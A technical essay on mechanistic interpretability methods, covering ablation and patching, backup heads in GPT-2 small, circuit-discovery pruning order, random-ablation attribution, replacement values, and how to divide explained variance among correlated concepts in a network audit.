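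Heimersheim and Nanda described the first two cases in 2024 as OR and AND gates. Noising detects both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron also requires "Peace" as input. Denoising therefore attributes the whole effect to the neuron, although noising shows that the answer also depends on the head.

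A third measurement can distinguish the rows of the table:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

The interaction is +1 if either component suffices, −1 if both are needed and 0 if each supplies half.

### Backups and compensation

Much of the evidence from real networks comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output.

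Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's preference for the correct name over the other, measured as a difference in logits, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction is positive, as in the first row of the table. Earlier work on another model, cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, found that compensation offset about 70% of a removed component's effect.

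Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore rank heads by how much more each one matters once the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score from the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The order of removal is informative here because a head's importance depends on which other heads are missing.

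Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups wake up at all. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal λ in these neurons from +1, its normal value, to −1, its value for the opposite statement, and measured what later components contributed:

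contribution = own part + γλ

Straight lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at intermediate strengths well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A spare that switches on would instead contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and more after that. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

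The figures from Gong and colleagues fit this account, since their backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal. Under either account, the effect of removing a component is its own contribution minus whatever the rest of the network makes up, so a small effect does not show that the component contributes little.

Other experiments show that single removals can be badly misleading. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing components one at a time on a sorting task lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1% each, but removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three connections in GPT-2 small. Cutting any one left accuracy on indirect objects at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the second cut pushed the model towards the wrong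 name as well as removing information.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model of gene activity. Removing two related features together usually had less effect than the sum of the two separate removals, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy, but in the table, the interaction is negative when both components are needed. A backup would produce a ratio above 1. When a paper describes components as "redundant", it therefore helps to check the single and joint effects behind the claim.

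### Pruning order in circuit discovery

A circuit is a small set of a network's connections that can perform a task largely without the rest. Many algorithms find one by deleting connections in sequence, so their results can depend on the deletion order. ACDC, the method of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works backwards. It overwrites one connection at a time, and if the output changes by less than a threshold, it deletes that connection before testing the next.

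When either of two connections is enough on its own, greedy pruning removes the first one it tests, which looks dispensable, and the second then looks essential. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that greedy pruning recovers only part of an OR gate, and that the search order determines which part.

By default, ACDC tests the heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues varied this order and kept everything else the same. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections and answered about 91% of prompts correctly. Only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

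Small differences in the data can have the same effect as a new fitting order. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits extracted with common tokens looked different from those extracted with rare ones. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So the differences between the circuits are not good evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. As a check, the researchers trained small models that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

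There are several remedies, each with a weakness:

- Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. If two connections are exactly interchangeable, however, each may survive in only half the runs, and a majority rule could discard both.
- *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit. This makes the result depend less on any one order, but the smallest circuit still tends to leave out the alternatives.
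- Chen, Yang and colleagues run the search with both noising and denoising. Connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find contribute independently. The two searches must return circuits of about the same size, or the method will put some independent connections in the wrong group.

The last approach comes closest to describing how the components relate instead of giving one of them the credit. It also made ACDC's results more stable. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the average difference between two runs fell by about 22 connections.

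### Fitting many random ablations jointly

Component attribution avoids a deletion order by removing many components at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove a random 5% or 10% of a network's components, record the output for one image, and repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random selections. They then fit a single linear regression:

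output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ × (1 if component i is present, 0 if it is ablated)

The weight wᵢ is the component's attribution. Although this is a regression, its predictors record what the experimenter did to the network. Random selection makes these predictors almost uncorrelated, as in a balanced experiment, so the fitting order hardly matters.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components. For new random ablations of the same size, the correlations between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.75, 0.65 and 0.76. Adding up the effects of single removals gave correlations of only 0.52, 0.34 and 0.65.

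The analyst still has to choose what fraction of the components to remove, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of order. Let α be the probability that each component is missing. When either A or B suffices, A makes a difference only if B is missing, so its weight is α. When both are needed, A makes a difference only if B is present, so its weight is 1 − α. With α at 5%, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, close to the results of removing one component from the full network. With α at 50%, both are 0.5, the average over orders. Weights calculated for one amount of damage may predict poorly under another. In the second classifier, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when the tests removed 10% of the components instead of 5%.

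### Replacement values outside the normal range

Shah and colleagues also caution that ablating a component does not truly remove it, because later layers still receive a value, possibly one they never receive in normal use. Setting a component's output to zero also deletes the constant part of that output, which later layers may rely on. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) warns that this damage inflates the component's apparent importance, and uses the component's average output instead of zero.

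Ahmad and colleagues show that even the strength and direction of the intervention can be accidental. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so that the midpoint, 4, favours neither. Setting the neuron to 0 to remove the signal moves it four times as far from the midpoint as a real false statement would. This more than reverses the signal if the statement was true, and strengthens it if the statement was false.

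Mean ablation can go wrong in a similar way. If the average over the dataset is 4 but a particular pair of statements has the values 4.3 and 4.1, the replacement is lower than both. Patching with the value from the paired statement avoids this, because the component takes that value on an actual input. That value may still never occur together with the other activations on any input.

The choice of replacement can matter a great deal, but it does not always change the conclusion. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components by swapping in values from other prompts, by zeroing and by mean ablation, and all three methods put the same group first. In the pruning experiments by Chen, Jin and colleagues, however, ACDC's circuits at the same threshold had an average of 353 connections with swapped values and 2,195 with zeros.

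### Effects that observed activations cannot determine

An analyst might hope to avoid these artificial states by estimating effects from ordinary activations alone. Guo and colleagues prove that this can be impossible. Their result covers any score computed from observed activations and outputs, including correlations and regression coefficients. Such data are compatible with every possible value of an intervention's average effect, positive or negative, under these conditions:

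- The average change that the intervention makes to the activation lies outside the span of the observed differences, meaning that no weighted sum of differences between observed activations can reproduce it.
- The analyst considers a range of possible functions from activation to output. This range includes the true function, and adding any linear function plus a constant to a member gives another member.
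- The functions are smooth and do not grow too fast, and the intervention's changes have a finite mean square.

In the example with two identical coordinates, the true output is h₂, but h₂ + c(h₁ − h₂) fits the data equally well for any number c, because h₁ = h₂ on every observed input. Under this formula, raising h₁ alone by 1 changes the output by c. More data in which h₁ = h₂ cannot determine c.

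The experiments by Guo and colleagues easily met the first condition. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences within each group span at most ten dimensions of a much larger space, and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside that span. A large and varied auditing dataset could span every direction, in which case this proof would not apply. The second condition fails for anyone who has the network's weights, because the weights determine the function. One backward pass per prompt then gives the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation.

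Guo and colleagues tested how well gradients and linear probes predict the effect of removing single sparse autoencoder features in four language models. In the cases where the output changed, gradients predicted the direction of the change 91% to 97% of the time, and linear probes only 17% to 35%. Part of this gap arises because each probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens. The researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

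Gradients accurately predicted the effects of small changes, but when the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most of the real effects differed from the prediction by more than half. A gradient in the intact network also fails to detect backup components. If either of two components suffices, a small change to one has no effect while the other is working, so both have a gradient of zero.

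## What decides between these views

Analysts can resolve some of the disagreement by specifying what a percentage describes. The rest depends on whether a false positive or a missed cause does more harm, and on what counts as the right answer in experiments that compare the rules.

### Matching the rule to the claim

A percentage can describe the auditing dataset, the network's representation, or the causes of its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often collect evidence for one kind of claim and then make another. In their example, if a layer's activations predict which prompts a language model refuses, refusal is decodable from that layer. To show that the activations affect refusal, a researcher has to change them. The result still holds only for the conditions tested, and it doesn't show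 that the layer contains the only mechanism responsible.

Experiments with robots show that a concept can be readable from a network's activations yet have little influence on a particular output. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied four networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In ten simulated scenes with six objects each, they changed only the object named in the instruction. Linear probes could identify the newly named object from the activations with high accuracy, but the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the new one in 0.5% to 13.0%. A staged attribution could correctly assign a large share of such a layer's activations to the instruction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the instruction determines which object the robot picks up. Replacing the instruction with an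 unrelated sentence did lower success at the original task from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%, so a claim about causes has to specify the output as well as the concept.

Two statements can also seem to conflict when both are true. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a function that averages two inputs, which are always equal in the data. Each input has a unique credit of zero because the other already determines the result, yet the function uses both. They conclude that researchers should benchmark importance methods against one another only if the methods are meant to measure the same notion of relevance.

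The rules fit different claims:

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| People could describe much of this layer with these labels | Joint R² of the labels, with nothing fitted before them |
| This concept predicts the layer in these data | Its credit when fitted first |
| This concept adds something that the other components lack | Its credit when fitted last |
| These components carry the same information | Their shared credit, undivided |
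| A formula captures this much of the model, and the remainder is separate | An orthogonal split, stating which part keeps the overlap |
| The components deserve these parts of a fixed total, and no order is better than another | Order-averaged credit |
| The network uses this concept to produce its output | The effect of an intervention |

No single number can support several of these rows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) makes the same point about predictive models, where each importance score can reveal at most one type of association.

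A high joint R² also doesn't show that the individual components are right. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. When those features were more strongly correlated, the autoencoders explained more of the variance but scored slightly lower at detecting the features.

### The cost of each kind of error

Strongest-first ranking guards against false positives, while the range over all orders guards against missed causes. An auditor can compare the two costs directly. Suppose a concept correlates with a confirmed cause and has probability p of being a cause itself. If it is not one, investigating it wastes an effort F. If it is one, ignoring it does harm M. Investigating is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

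p > F/(F + M)

If missing a shortcut is 20 times as bad as running an unnecessary test, the auditor should investigate any concept whose probability of being a shortcut is above 1/21, or about 5%.

Rane and colleagues prefer a short list because researchers can use it to choose their next experiments. They also advise users to confirm the listed concepts with targeted tests. These tests can remove a false positive, but they cannot find a cause the audit left out. This is a reason to start with a longer list when follow-up tests take little effort.

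Networks can also rely on several shortcuts at once. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image classifiers that could use the background, a watermark, or both relied more on the background than on the watermark. When both were available, performance fell between the two single-shortcut cases, which the paper attributes to weaker reliance on the background. If auditors reported only the background, developers might remove it and leave the watermark in place.

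Averaging over orders mistakenly credits components that merely correlate with a cause, as in "Shapley's joke". The proportional method of Herin and colleagues avoids this if the analyst can estimate the effects precisely. For noisy data, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) proposes first selecting the variables that matter, then dividing the credit among them with the proportional method and setting the rest to zero. This reduces false positives, but a cause that the selection step misses gets no credit.

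### The ToyBrains comparison

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods using ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes. Sixteen attributes set the position, colour and intensity of the shapes. One of them, which has no label, carries the signal that a network should learn. Each of the others depends on one labelled concept. Two of these fifteen concepts also influence the outcome, so a network can use them as shortcuts. The other thirteen are visible in the image but do not affect the outcome.

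The researchers added 85 concepts with no effect on the image to the 15 real ones, for a pool of 100. Of the 85, 60 are decoys that each correlate with one real concept at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, three influence only the outcome, and 22 are unrelated to anything. They trained 90 networks, one for each combination of six causal scenarios, five sets of layer widths and three random seeds. They audited each network on 500 test images, using 30 concepts from the pool and the outcome label, which stands in for the missing signal.

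A variable's true credit is the amount of a layer's variance that comes from setting that variable to each of its possible values while the others vary as usual. This is zero for the 85 concepts without an effect. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated credits, after each set is rescaled to add up to 1. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the credit is assigned to the wrong variables.

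| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (credit when fitted first) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (credit when fitted last) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (credit when fitted last) |

Order-averaged R² was one of the seven alternatives, so its error was at least 0.52 at one internal layer and at least 0.39 at the other. For each alternative, the two shortcut concepts and the correlated decoys together accounted for 65% to 79% of the error at these layers.

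ICON also had lower error than the alternatives with many concepts or small datasets. One layer before the output, its error stayed near 0.20 as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 100, while the alternatives' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. At the same layer, credit when fitted last needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's error with about 250.

It also matters which layer a claim is about. The thirteen concepts that are visible but irrelevant to the outcome account for 72% to 84% of the true credit two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% at the output.

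These results are good evidence for using ICON to screen networks when labelled images are scarce. They are weaker evidence for strongest-first ranking, because much of ICON's advantage may come from reducing the layer and the labels to a few latent pairs before ranking. An irrelevant label explains about 1/n of the remaining variance by chance, or 0.2% with 500 images. Thirty-one such labels would explain about 6%, which is substantial in a layer where the real concepts explain little. Measuring each concept's credit when it is fitted last and using regression coefficients both gave unrelated concepts three to seven times as much credit as ICON did. Those concepts were not correlated with anything, so the rule for dividing shared credit cannot explain the difference.

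The result at the output supports this reading, because ICON amounts to strongest-first ranking there and the credit-when-fitted-last rule did slightly better. Separating the two ingredients would require combining ICON's reduction with each of the other rules.

### Two causes that are correlated

The design of ToyBrains also favors a rule that gives shared credit to the strongest concept. The sixteen variables that shape the images vary independently, so the real concepts never overlap with each other. They overlap mainly with decoys, whose true credit is zero, so the stronger concept should get all the shared credit. The outcome label is a partial exception because it depends on the two shortcut concepts as well as the signal, but it is only a stand-in for a cause. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about two real causes that are correlated with each other. This is an inference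 from the design, since Rane and colleagues did not simulate that case.

The formulas for two components show how much fitting order could matter. Suppose two causes have a correlation of 0.6, and the weaker one's direct effect ranges from zero to the size of the stronger one's. The weaker cause's true share is what it would contribute if an experimenter varied the two independently. The table assumes unlimited data and rescales all credits to add up to 100%, as the ToyBrains comparison does.

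| Weaker effect ÷ stronger effect | True share of the weaker cause | Strongest first | Order-averaged | Fitted first | Fitted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 4% | 30% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 11% | 40% | 44% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the first row resembles the decoys in ToyBrains. Strongest-first ranking is closer to the truth than averaging when the weaker effect is less than about 57% of the stronger one, and averaging is closer above that threshold.

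Crediting each cause with the variance it adds when fitted last gives the true share in every row, as does the proportional method. But rescaling these credits into shares hides how small they are. In the last row, the two credits add up to only 40% of the variance that the causes explain together, and at higher correlations they can be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated both situations, adding twelve irrelevant features each time. In the first dataset, three causes each had a highly correlated proxy that did not affect the response. In the second, the response depended on both members of three highly correlated pairs. The lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, gave no weight to the second member of each pair in either dataset. This is right for the first dataset but wrong for the second if the claim is about which features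 the function depends on. Scoring each feature by what it added when fitted last also failed in the second dataset. With 500 examples, leaving out any one of the six features made so little difference that they scored no higher than irrelevant features.

A modified ToyBrains experiment could settle the question for networks. Researchers would correlate the two shortcut concepts, for example at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and vary the ratio of their effects on the outcome. When causes are correlated, the variance a concept explains on its own no longer equals the effect of setting it, so they would need to draw new images that change one attribute and hold the other fixed. Keeping the decoys would let them count false positives and missed causes in the same test. They would also run each rule with and without ICON's reduction to latent pairs. The formulas predict that strongest-first ranking would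 not have the lowest error when both shortcuts affect the outcome equally. If it did, its advantage would extend well beyond decoys.

### Auditing a claim about known concepts

Suppose a developer reports that known concepts explain 49% of a layer, which for simplicity is a single neuron. The explanation has two components, one labelled concept (a disease) and one unlabelled dictionary feature. Each is either present or absent in any given image. As in the earlier example with two equal components, both correlate with the neuron at 0.7 and with each other at 0.8. An auditor has 5,000 labelled images.

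The auditor first refits the explanation in the reverse order and reports the range of the disease label's credit, 5.4% to 49.0%.

The next step is to write down the question and the fitting order that answers it. Fitting the disease first shows how much of the neuron people could describe with the disease label, which is 49%. The unlabelled feature then adds only 5.4%, but this is weak evidence that the feature hardly matters, because the disease adds just as little when the feature is fitted first.

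The auditor then balances the data. If the disease and the feature are each present in half of the images, a correlation of 0.8 means 2,250 images have both, 2,250 have neither, 250 have only the disease, and 250 have only the feature. Giving the 500 mismatched images a weight of 5 and the others a weight of about 0.56 makes each of the four combinations count as 1,250 images.

With many concepts or continuous ones, an auditor can use permutation weighting to look for suitable weights. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses this technique to weaken the correlation between unwanted concepts and class labels in training data. The technique shuffles the class labels in a copy of the dataset, trains a classifier to distinguish the copy from the original, and calculates the weights from the classifier's probabilities. In the audit, mismatched images would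 be five times as common in the shuffled copy as in the original, which is why their weight is 5.

| Fit | Disease label | Unlabelled feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease first | 49.0% | 5.4% | 54.4% |
| Feature first | 5.4% | 49.0% | 54.4% |
| Balanced data, either order | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The last row assumes that the neuron responds to the two components in the same way after weighting. That row describes a different population, in which the disease and the feature are unrelated, so it does not replace the 49%. Weighting also reduces precision, because the 5,000 images carry about as much information as 1,800 equally weighted ones. If there were no mismatched images, no weights could balance the data, and the auditor would have to collect or generate some.

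The last step is to intervene, using edited or synthetic images that differ only in the disease, much as Jiang and colleagues kept each scene fixed and changed only the instruction. In the joint fit, both standardised coefficients are 0.39. A standardised yes-or-no variable increases by 2 from absent to present when each value is equally common. If the fit describes a causal effect, adding the disease to an image while holding the feature at its original value should therefore raise the neuron's activation by about 0.78 standard deviations. If the neuron's activation doesn't change, the label probably stands for something else missing from the list.

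Even a clear response would show only that the disease affects this neuron. To find out whether the neuron affects the diagnosis, the auditor has to overwrite the neuron's value and measure the output. Before that test, the developer could say that the disease label explains 49% of the neuron's variance in these 5,000 images when fitted first, 5.4% when fitted after the unlabelled feature, and about 20% in either order when the two are balanced.
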